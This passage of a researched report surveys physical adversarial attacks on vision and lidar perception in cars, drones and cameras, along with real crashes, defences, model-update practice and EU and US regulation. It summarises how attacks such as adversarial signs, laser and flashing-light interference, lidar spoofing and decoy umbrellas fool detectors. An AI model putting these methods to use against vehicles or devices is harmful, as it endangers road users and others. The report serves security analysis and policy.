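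Some of the same researchers later projected patterns onto real surfaces. *SlowPerception* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports an average delay of 2.5 seconds in physical tests and a 97% success rate in driving simulators, where success meant effects such as a collision or a missed stop sign. An attacker would need to know the detector and bring a projector close to the victim, perhaps on another car or a drone. Daylight would also weaken the projection. A developer could reduce the delay by limiting how many objects the tracker stores, but the tracker might then discard a real pedestrian along with the phantom objects.

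Attacks that waste energy through inputs or poisoned training data belong to the same family, which Huang and colleagues call energy-latency attacks and other researchers call *sponge attacks*. Their effect on battery life depends on what else the device powers. If a small drone uses 150 watts to fly and 10 watts for its computer, doubling the computer's consumption shortens the flight by only 6%. The same attack could nearly halve the battery life of a camera that uses most of its power for computing.

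### Signs and traffic lights

In 2019, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* reported that altered signs could consistently fool one car's commercial recognition system. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a paper for the NDSS 2025 security conference, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) found that such attacks rarely work on other cars. They tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs from four recent car models, driving each car past the signs at 5 mph (8 km/h), starting about 50 meters away.

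The team tested three published attacks, each designed on two public detectors, against five combinations of car and sign. In 28 of the 30 resulting tests, the attack failed in all three runs. In the other two, both against the same car's stop sign recognition, it succeeded every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% reported in the original papers for attacks transferred to other models.

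Wang and colleagues suggest that one reason is a feature they call spatial memorization. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car might recognize it. A fake sign has to work only once. If an attack succeeds with probability p at each of n independent moments, the chances are

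hiding a sign: pⁿ

faking a sign: 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With ten such moments, an attack with a 90% chance of hiding the sign at each one succeeds in only 35% of drives, while a fake sign with just a 10% chance of working each time succeeds in 65%. When the team recalculated earlier results this way, the success rates of some attacks fell from a reported 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less, even with white-box access.

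This memory makes hiding a sign harder, but it doesn't explain which cars resisted the attacks. The attacks fooled only one car, which had this memory, and all of them failed on the only car without it. Most of the failures more likely happened because patterns designed on public detectors transferred poorly to the cars' own models. An attacker could avoid that problem by copying the model from the same kind of car.

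The low speed also made the test easier for the cars. At 5 mph, a car has 22 seconds to recognize a sign 50 meters away, but at 30 mph it has less than four. However, the test measured whether the sign appeared on the car's display, and a driver who looks at the road can still see a stop sign with a sticker on it.

A different attack targets traffic light recognition. Many cameras read a picture row by row, so a laser that flashes at the right moment can add a colored stripe across the light in the image. *Rolling Colors* (2022) tested this on two recognition systems and five cameras, including one used in Teslas, and showed that it could also work against a moving vehicle. The best average success rate was 86.25% for making green look red, but only 30% for the more dangerous mistake of making red look green.

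### Light aimed at cameras and lidar

Many cameras use high dynamic range (HDR) imaging, which combines exposures of different lengths into one picture so that both dark and bright areas remain visible. This works only if the lighting stays the same between exposures. Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, aimed a flashing light at such cameras. The flashes reach some exposures more than others, and when the camera combines them, the picture can come out darker than without the light.

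The light flashes 120 times per second, a multiple of the common camera frame rates of 24, 30 and 60. At those rates, the flashes arrive at roughly the same point in every frame, so the attacker doesn't have to synchronize with the camera.

The team tested a comma 3X, a device that adds driver assistance to ordinary cars, in a parked car with a 2-watt light 3 meters away. In 23.0% of frames, the area around a traffic cone became at least 50% darker. The device's screen also stopped showing any planned path. The team did not test whether a moving car would hit the cone.

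Distance and daylight limit the attack. In simulations at 4 meters, a 20-watt light darkened the picture by 80% at night but changed its brightness by less than 4% in daytime. The effect dropped sharply beyond about 10 meters, which a car at 30 m/s covers in a third of a second. A roadside attacker would therefore have little time, but an attacker driving in slow traffic would have more.

HDR may also not fully explain the darkening. A camera without it showed severe darkening in 27% to 30% of frames, although extreme darkening was much rarer. The proposed defense discards any exposure that conflicts with the others. It found the bad exposure in all 756 cases in a controlled test, but the researchers haven't tried it inside a commercial camera.

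Attacks on lidar rely on precise timing. A lidar measures how long its laser pulse takes to return, so an attacker can create a false point by sending her own pulse. To make an object appear 10 meters away, her pulse must arrive 67 billionths of a second after the lidar fires. An error of 10 billionths of a second moves the point by 1.5 meters.

In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), every attempt to create an obstacle in Apollo by simply replaying false lidar points failed. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) describes point patterns meant to imitate a car 5 to 8 meters ahead. Spoofing experiments on a Velodyne VLP-16, an older lidar, determined which false points an attacker could produce. The patterns fooled detectors about 80% of the time, but this rate measures the detectors' response to false points, not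 success against a moving car.

Newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses or give them a recognizable signature, which makes false points harder to insert. Hiding real objects from these lidars may be easier. In 2025, researchers from UC Irvine and Keio University reported doing this to a car driving at 60 km/h, so defenders can no longer assume that an attacker needs a slow or parked target. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) instead uses false points to make a vehicle misjudge its own position, which could cause it to leave its lane even if it detects every obstacle correctly.

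### Drones that follow a person

Many consumer drones can follow a person at a constant distance. The drone draws a box around the person and adjusts its distance to keep the box the same size. If the box shrinks to half its height, the drone behaves as if the person were twice as far away and halves the real distance.

Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025), in *FlyTrap*, used this to pull drones toward them. The person being followed opens an umbrella printed with a pattern that includes something like a small human figure. The tracker locks onto the figure and the drone approaches. They flew each of three commercial drones ten times:

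| Drone | Initial distance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | Came within 9 m in six flights and within 6 m in three; never crashed |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | Crashed in six flights |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | Crashed in eight flights |

The team demonstrated that nine meters is close enough to capture a drone with a net gun. In one recorded flight, the Mini 4 Pro approached at 5 m/s while descending at 2.5 m/s.

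The attacker had no access to the commercial drones' models. Only one of the umbrellas the team printed fooled these drones, and its pattern came from MixFormer, a public tracker. With white-box access, the attack brought the team's own drone within 9 meters in every trial, but for safety a person carried that drone along the ground instead of flying it.

Someone being stalked with a drone could use the umbrella in self-defense, and a smuggler could use it to bring down a police drone. If a manufacturer fixes the flaw, both uses will become harder.

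### Crashes without an attacker

None of these attacks seems to have caused a publicly known crash, but ordinary failures have killed people. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. With each change it discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path.

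The software recognized the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking to avoid false alarms. At about 19 m/s, the car travelled about 19 meters during that wait. The safety driver was looking at her phone. The longest delay in this crash came from a design decision, not a slow computer.

Current US investigations of Tesla concern cars sold to the public. In October 2024, the road safety regulator NHTSA began investigating how Tesla's Full Self-Driving software (FSD), which requires driver supervision, performs in poor visibility. In March 2026, it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). This step typically precedes a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

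The agency is investigating whether the software fails to detect when conditions such as sun glare or fog impair its cameras, and so doesn't warn the driver properly. It lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. CBT News reports that a Tesla update meant to address the problem might have prevented only three of them.

A separate NHTSA investigation concerns cars that allegedly broke traffic laws while using FSD. In a December 2025 letter to Tesla, NHTSA (2025) wrote that it would assess how well the software detects and responds to traffic signals, signs and lane markings.

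Nine crashes among more than three million cars don't give a reliable crash rate. Electrek reports that Tesla may have under-reported relevant crashes. A June 2026 letter from the Office of Senator Markey (2026) cited a Reuters investigation that found that Tesla's safety statistics were misleading and that NHTSA's data had gaps. Without knowing how far the cars drove in fog or glare, nobody can tell whether drivers without FSD would have crashed less often.

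The visibility investigation covers model years 2016 to 2026, according to E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla’s ‘full self-driving’ mode*, so the cars contain several generations of computers. Elon Musk said in January 2025 that Tesla would have to replace the older Hardware 3 computer for customers who had bought FSD. His statement is good evidence that the older computer limits which software a car can run, but not that slow computing caused a crash. NHTSA describes the suspected defect as a failure to recognize poor visibility. A faster computer might run a better model, but it can't recover detail that glare has removed from the picture.

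Flashing lights can also disrupt object detection when nobody intends harm. Feldman, Shams and colleagues found that emergency vehicle lights make a detector's confidence fluctuate, especially in the dark. The problem affected several detectors and commercial driver-assistance systems. A car may therefore detect an ambulance less reliably when the ambulance's lights are flashing.

### When someone else gets the hardware

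Someone who buys or captures a vehicle can study its computer for as long as they like. In December 2023, three researchers from the Technical University of Berlin showed how they took control of a Tesla Autopilot board with about 600 euros' worth of equipment. They briefly lowered the processor's supply voltage at a critical moment, causing an error that let them bypass its protections. They could then extract code, secret keys and user data, including a deleted video.

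With that much control, an attacker could also copy the neural networks and use them to prepare a cross-device attack, though the researchers didn't demonstrate one. They pointed out that the same access could help people involved in a crash, who otherwise depend on Tesla for much of the evidence.

Military drones are much more likely to fall into hostile hands. In the war in Ukraine, both sides also jam the radio links that pilots use to steer attack drones. Some drones therefore carry a model that takes over near the target. The pilot selects an object on the screen, and the drone keeps following it if the link fails. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation had raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to about 70–80%. Those figures don't measure how often the selected object was a legitimate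 target.

A tracker follows an object's appearance without identifying the object, so if a military truck passes behind a bus, the drone may continue toward the bus. When the link is down, the pilot can't see the mistake or call off the attack. The risk is greater if the drone also chooses its own target, because no person has looked at that object. US military policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but doesn't require a person to approve every strike.

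In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence agency published an analysis of the V2U, a Russian drone that the agency said could search for and select targets by itself. The drone contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin module. Horvath and colleagues recovered model weights from the radio emissions of boards in the same family. An army that extracts the model from one captured drone could use it to find camouflage or decoys that mislead the others. Nobody seems to have published evidence of an army doing this.

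A drone could erase its keys when it loses power or detects that someone has opened it. This protects the model better after a crash than after a capture with a net, because a netted drone may still be intact and switched on.

### What redundancy has been shown to catch

Redundancy means having a second way to detect a danger or avoid it. Newsday notes that Tesla's cars rely only on cameras, while other self-driving cars add lidar. If an attacker hides a pedestrian from the lidar, a camera may still detect her. Zhang, Luo and colleagues conclude that combining sensors makes attacks on a single sensor much harder, but found that researchers had tested only 4 of 59 relevant attacks on systems that combine sensors. Some attacks fool two sensors at once. One team designed a physical object that both cameras and lidar failed to detect.

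Combining different sensors doesn't prevent mistakes by the planner. Waymo's driverless cars have cameras, radar and lidar, but in December 2025 the company recalled their software because cars had illegally passed stopped school buses. The cars had failed to apply the rule about stopped school buses correctly.

A stored map can reveal that a stop sign is missing from the camera's picture, but it can't help with pedestrians or with temporary signs that aren't on the map. A car can also check two cameras with different fields of view against each other. *Sequence-Preserving Dual-FoV Defense for Traffic Sign and Light Recognition in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) combines this with other defenses and reports that the attack success rate fell by about half, from 37.4% to 18.2%.

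Software can also check whether an object moves and changes shape plausibly. Xie and colleagues tested three such checks against their umbrella. One, PercepGuard, raised an alarm in 60.7% of cases, but in only 2.8% after they redesigned the pattern to avoid it. Another, VOGUES, raised an alarm in 66.3% of cases when a person carried an ordinary umbrella, so a drone that stopped at every alarm would be unusable in the rain.

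A simple, independent emergency brake has better evidence behind it, at least for ordinary failures. Uber had switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, so that the two systems wouldn't interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the Tempe crash with its system on. According to the NTSB, the simulated car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and slowed to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations were the manufacturer's own and didn't include an attacker. Such a brake would offer less protection if it relied on the same camera as the main system.

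When a self-driving car detects a fault, it is supposed to bring itself to a safe stop, but it needs accurate information about its surroundings to determine what is safe. In October 2023, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi pulled over, dragging her about 6 meters. Staying where it was would have been safer, but the software had not recognized that she was under the car.

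## Repairing devices already in use, and who must do it

A programmer can fix an app that crashes when it reads past the end of a list by correcting the line responsible, but no single line causes a model to miss cyclists at dusk. The maker has to train the model further on pictures of cyclists at dusk, which changes weights that it also uses to recognize pedestrians, dogs and parked cars. The maker then has to compress the new model and test every version on the chip that will run it, because rounding during compression can undo part of the repair.

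As with compression, a new model can make new mistakes even when its average accuracy is good. If it corrects 300 old errors and makes 200 new ones, its accuracy improves, but the owner of a device that used to work may notice only the new errors.

Repairs against deliberate attacks also tend not to last, because an attacker can copy the updated model and calculate a new attack pattern, whereas correcting a line of code usually removes the bug for good.

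Sometimes the maker can change the code around the model without changing the model itself. For example, lowering the Wyze camera's alert threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 would have caught the person holding a picture of a dog, but it would also have caused more false alarms. It wouldn't have caught the person holding a picture of a car, because the model didn't detect that person at all.

### Sending out a new model

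Before release, the maker runs the old and new models on the same inputs and examines every output that changed. Some makers continue this comparison on customers' devices in *shadow mode*, where both models run but the device uses only the old model's outputs. This tests the new model on real scenes but can double the computation. The microcontroller detector that takes 2.4 seconds per frame would take nearly five in shadow mode.

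The maker then signs the update. The signature should cover the model, its input code, the version number and the type of device, since a genuine model for one chip may fail on another.

A signature alone doesn't stop an attacker from reinstalling an old model, because the maker signed that one too. To prevent this *rollback*, the device records the lowest version number it will accept, in storage that ordinary software can't reset. After accepting version 8, for example, it refuses version 7.

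A staged release sends the update to a small share of devices first. If n devices run it without a serious failure, the highest failure rate p that is still plausible (at 95% confidence) comes from

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Even if 1,000 devices run without a failure, the true failure rate could still be 0.3%, or 3,000 failures among a million devices. The first group should also include every type of chip and a range of surroundings, because a test of a thousand cameras on sunny streets doesn't show how they will perform in snow.

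Finally, the device needs to be able to return to the old model if the new one fails. Many devices have two storage slots and keep the old model in one until the new model in the other is known to work. The device should raise its lowest accepted version number only after that. If the maker discovers a problem later, it can sign the old weights again as version 9, but that also brings back the flaw that version 8 repaired.

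The second slot needs enough storage for another copy of the model. The mobile version of Gemma 4 E2B needs about 1.1 GB of memory, so two copies could take over 2 GB of storage. Updates can also be large, because retraining may change nearly every weight, whereas a software patch may change only a few lines. Training only an adapter or the last layer keeps the download small but limits what the maker can repair.

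### Devices that the update doesn't reach

An offline device keeps its old model until someone brings it an update, for instance on a memory card or during a service visit. Meanwhile, an attacker can compare the old and new models to learn what the maker repaired, and attack the devices that still run the old one. A maker could set the model to stop working after a certain date, which may be acceptable for a photo filter but not for a car's emergency braking.

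If the corrected model is too large for an older device, the maker can distill a smaller one from it, with some loss of accuracy. Otherwise, the maker can switch off the affected feature or replace the hardware. Tesla's chief executive said the company would have to replace its older computer for some owners.

When support ends, the model usually keeps running with its known weaknesses unfixed. The software around it also becomes outdated. The stolen Flock camera ran a version of Android from 2017, and *Wansview IoT Camera Flaw Exposes Supply Chain Security Risks* (Underhill, 2026) reports decades-old software flaws in another maker's camera.

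### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) covers hardware and software that connect to a device or network, including most phones, apps and cameras. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), it covers software supplied for the user to run but usually not software that only runs remotely. A developer who moves a model from a server into an app may therefore take on new duties. The CRA excludes cars, certified aircraft and products made exclusively for defense.

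Its reporting duties began on September 11, 2026. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability must send an early warning to the authorities within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due 14 days after a corrective measure becomes available, so a manufacturer doesn't miss that deadline merely because retraining a model takes a long time. The manufacturer must also inform affected users.

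The other main duties start on December 11, 2027. Manufacturers will then have to handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter, and tell buyers when support ends. They must provide free security updates and, for most consumer products, install them automatically unless the user opts out.

Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that the reporting duty also covers products sold before December 2027, and Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* says it continues after support ends. The five-year repair duty generally doesn't cover those earlier products. A manufacturer may therefore have to report an attack on a camera bought today but have no duty under the CRA to repair it.

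Two of the rules are awkward to apply to models. Where technically feasible, manufacturers must separate security updates from updates that change functions. Retraining a model often changes both, because the same weights affect how well it resists an attack and what it classifies as a person. Manufacturers can also stop repairing old versions of their software if users can move to the latest one for free, but not if users would have to pay for new hardware, which protects owners whose devices cannot run the new model.

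A "substantial modification" makes an updated product legally new, so the manufacturer has to assess its conformity again. Orrick explains that an update qualifies if it changes the product's intended purpose or compliance, or significantly changes its security risks. Retraining a person detector to resist a printed pattern would probably not qualify, but adding face recognition probably would. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, welcomed the final guidance of July 2026 for reducing the chance that routine fixes cause heavy paperwork, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission publishes final Cyber Resilience Act implementation guidance*.

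### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It lists adversarial examples and poisoned training data among the attacks that providers must address where appropriate. It sets no minimum score, so providers have to justify the one they choose.

These requirements don't apply yet because the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, and August 2, 2028, for systems built into certain regulated products.

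Many on-device models will never have to meet Article 15. A system that identifies people's faces in a crowd is high-risk, but a home camera that only tells people from pets generally isn't. Article 15 also doesn't apply directly to cars, because the EU intends to add comparable requirements through its vehicle rules. For a high-risk product that the CRA covers, meeting the CRA's security requirements can also satisfy the cybersecurity part of Article 15, but the manufacturer still has to show accuracy and robustness separately.

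### Vehicles under UN Regulations 155 and 156

UN Regulation 155 requires a car manufacturer to have an approved system for managing cybersecurity, from development until after the cars are sold. The manufacturer must watch for new attacks, respond within a reasonable time and report to the approval authority at least once a year.

UN Regulation 156, on software updates, requires much of the procedure described above. The manufacturer must protect updates against tampering, record which software each approved system uses, and check beforehand whether an update affects anything the authority approved. A new detector for automatic emergency braking could therefore need approval before release. If an update fails, the car must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state.

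In the EU, both regulations have applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to nearly all new cars since July 2024. Neither sets a minimum accuracy for neural networks or guarantees owners updates for a fixed number of years.

### The US position

The United States doesn't apply the UN regulations. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles and repair defects mainly through recalls. A manufacturer that determines that a vehicle has a safety defect must notify the road safety regulator, NHTSA, within five working days and repair the defect for free, generally for 15 years after the first sale. NHTSA's cybersecurity guidance is voluntary. A 2025 Commerce Department rule bars certain driving software linked to China or Russia from model year 2027, but it doesn't address how manufacturers repair software.

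Manufacturers can recall cars by updating their software remotely. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars this way, with an Autopilot update that mainly strengthened the warnings to drivers. Four months later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate, partly because updated cars had crashed. Installing an update on every car is therefore weak evidence that the update fixed the problem.

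No general U.S. federal law sets security requirements or a support period for consumer cameras and other connected devices. A 2020 law covers devices that federal agencies buy. California requires "reasonable" security features, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead customers about security. The Cyber Trust Mark, a federal security label approved in 2024, is voluntary.

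### What the standards ask for

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers dangers that vehicles cause even though nothing in them has broken, such as when a camera can't recognize a pedestrian in low sun. It sorts driving situations by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. The manufacturer has to reduce the risk in the known hazardous situations, search for unknown ones, and continue monitoring after the cars are on the road. The standard excludes attacks on the vehicle's systems, which ISO/SAE 21434 covers. A muddy stop sign clearly falls under ISO 21448, but a sign that someone altered on purpose isn't clearly covered by either standard.

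ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies this kind of reasoning to machine learning in vehicles. It calls for safety requirements for the model, control over the training data, and an evidence-backed argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. A manufacturer that retrains the model has to check whether that argument still holds.

The European standards body ETSI has published a security baseline for AI, EN 304 223, that covers the stages from design to the disposal of models and data. Its most useful rule for on-device models is that developers should treat a major update as a new model and repeat the security tests.

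All these standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. They mostly prescribe a process, so a manufacturer can follow a standard carefully and still ship a detector that a printed pattern can defeat.

### Is a published adversarial patch a vulnerability?

Suppose researchers publish a printed pattern that reliably hides its wearer from a popular home security camera, and nobody knows of a burglar who has used it.

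The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act defines a vulnerability as "a weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit. The definition doesn't require anyone to break into the device. The Act's introduction also lists adversarial attacks among "AI specific vulnerabilities". A burglar who wears an adversarial pattern defeats the camera's purpose, on every copy that runs the same model.

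The manufacturer could reply that the camera's data and access controls remain intact, and that a burglar who hides behind a large cardboard box exploits no software flaw. The passage about AI-specific vulnerabilities concerns high-risk systems, which this camera probably isn't. Researchers can also find misleading inputs for almost every detector. If each one counted as a vulnerability, nobody could meet the CRA's requirement to sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities.

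That last objection is weaker than it seems, because under the CRA a vulnerability is exploitable only if an adversary could use it effectively "under practical operational conditions". The pictures that fooled the Wyze camera would probably not meet this test, since they stopped working after small changes in distance or angle, but a pattern that worked reliably across a front yard would. For a security camera, it seems better to read the CRA as treating such a pattern as a vulnerability, but the question is unsettled. Orrick notes that future guidance may address how the CRA and the AI Act fit together.

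Even on that reading, the manufacturer doesn't have to report the pattern yet. The duty applies only to active exploitation, which requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw, and the CRA's introduction exempts good-faith research. The manufacturer or the researchers may report it voluntarily. If a burglar later uses the pattern, the 24 hours start when the manufacturer becomes aware of it, and Addleshaw Goddard warns that a media report can be enough. But a camera that fails to detect a burglar sends no alert and may save no video, so the manufacturer may never learn of a successful attack.

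Under the CRA, the manufacturer of a camera sold from December 2027 would have to address the vulnerability the pattern exploits without delay, normally with an update. It might also have to withdraw or recall the camera, but only if the camera doesn't meet the CRA's requirements and the manufacturer can't correct it. The US has no equivalent duty for home cameras, though the Federal Trade Commission could take action over advertising that promised to detect every intruder.

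The case for a recall is much stronger if the pattern hides pedestrians from a car. US law doesn't require an injury before a recall. In 2015, Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles after two researchers took control of a Jeep over the internet, although no criminal was known to have done so. But that attack worked from far away and exploited flaws that the company could fix. A pattern affects only cars that pass it, and stealing a stop sign creates a similar danger without making every car defective.

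NHTSA would have to decide whether the risk is unreasonable, which depends on how reliably the pattern works at driving speed and whether other sensors still detect the pedestrian. It would also need an effective remedy. Retraining the model might work only briefly, so restricting the driving feature could be safer. A second kind of sensor might help more, but a software update can't add one.
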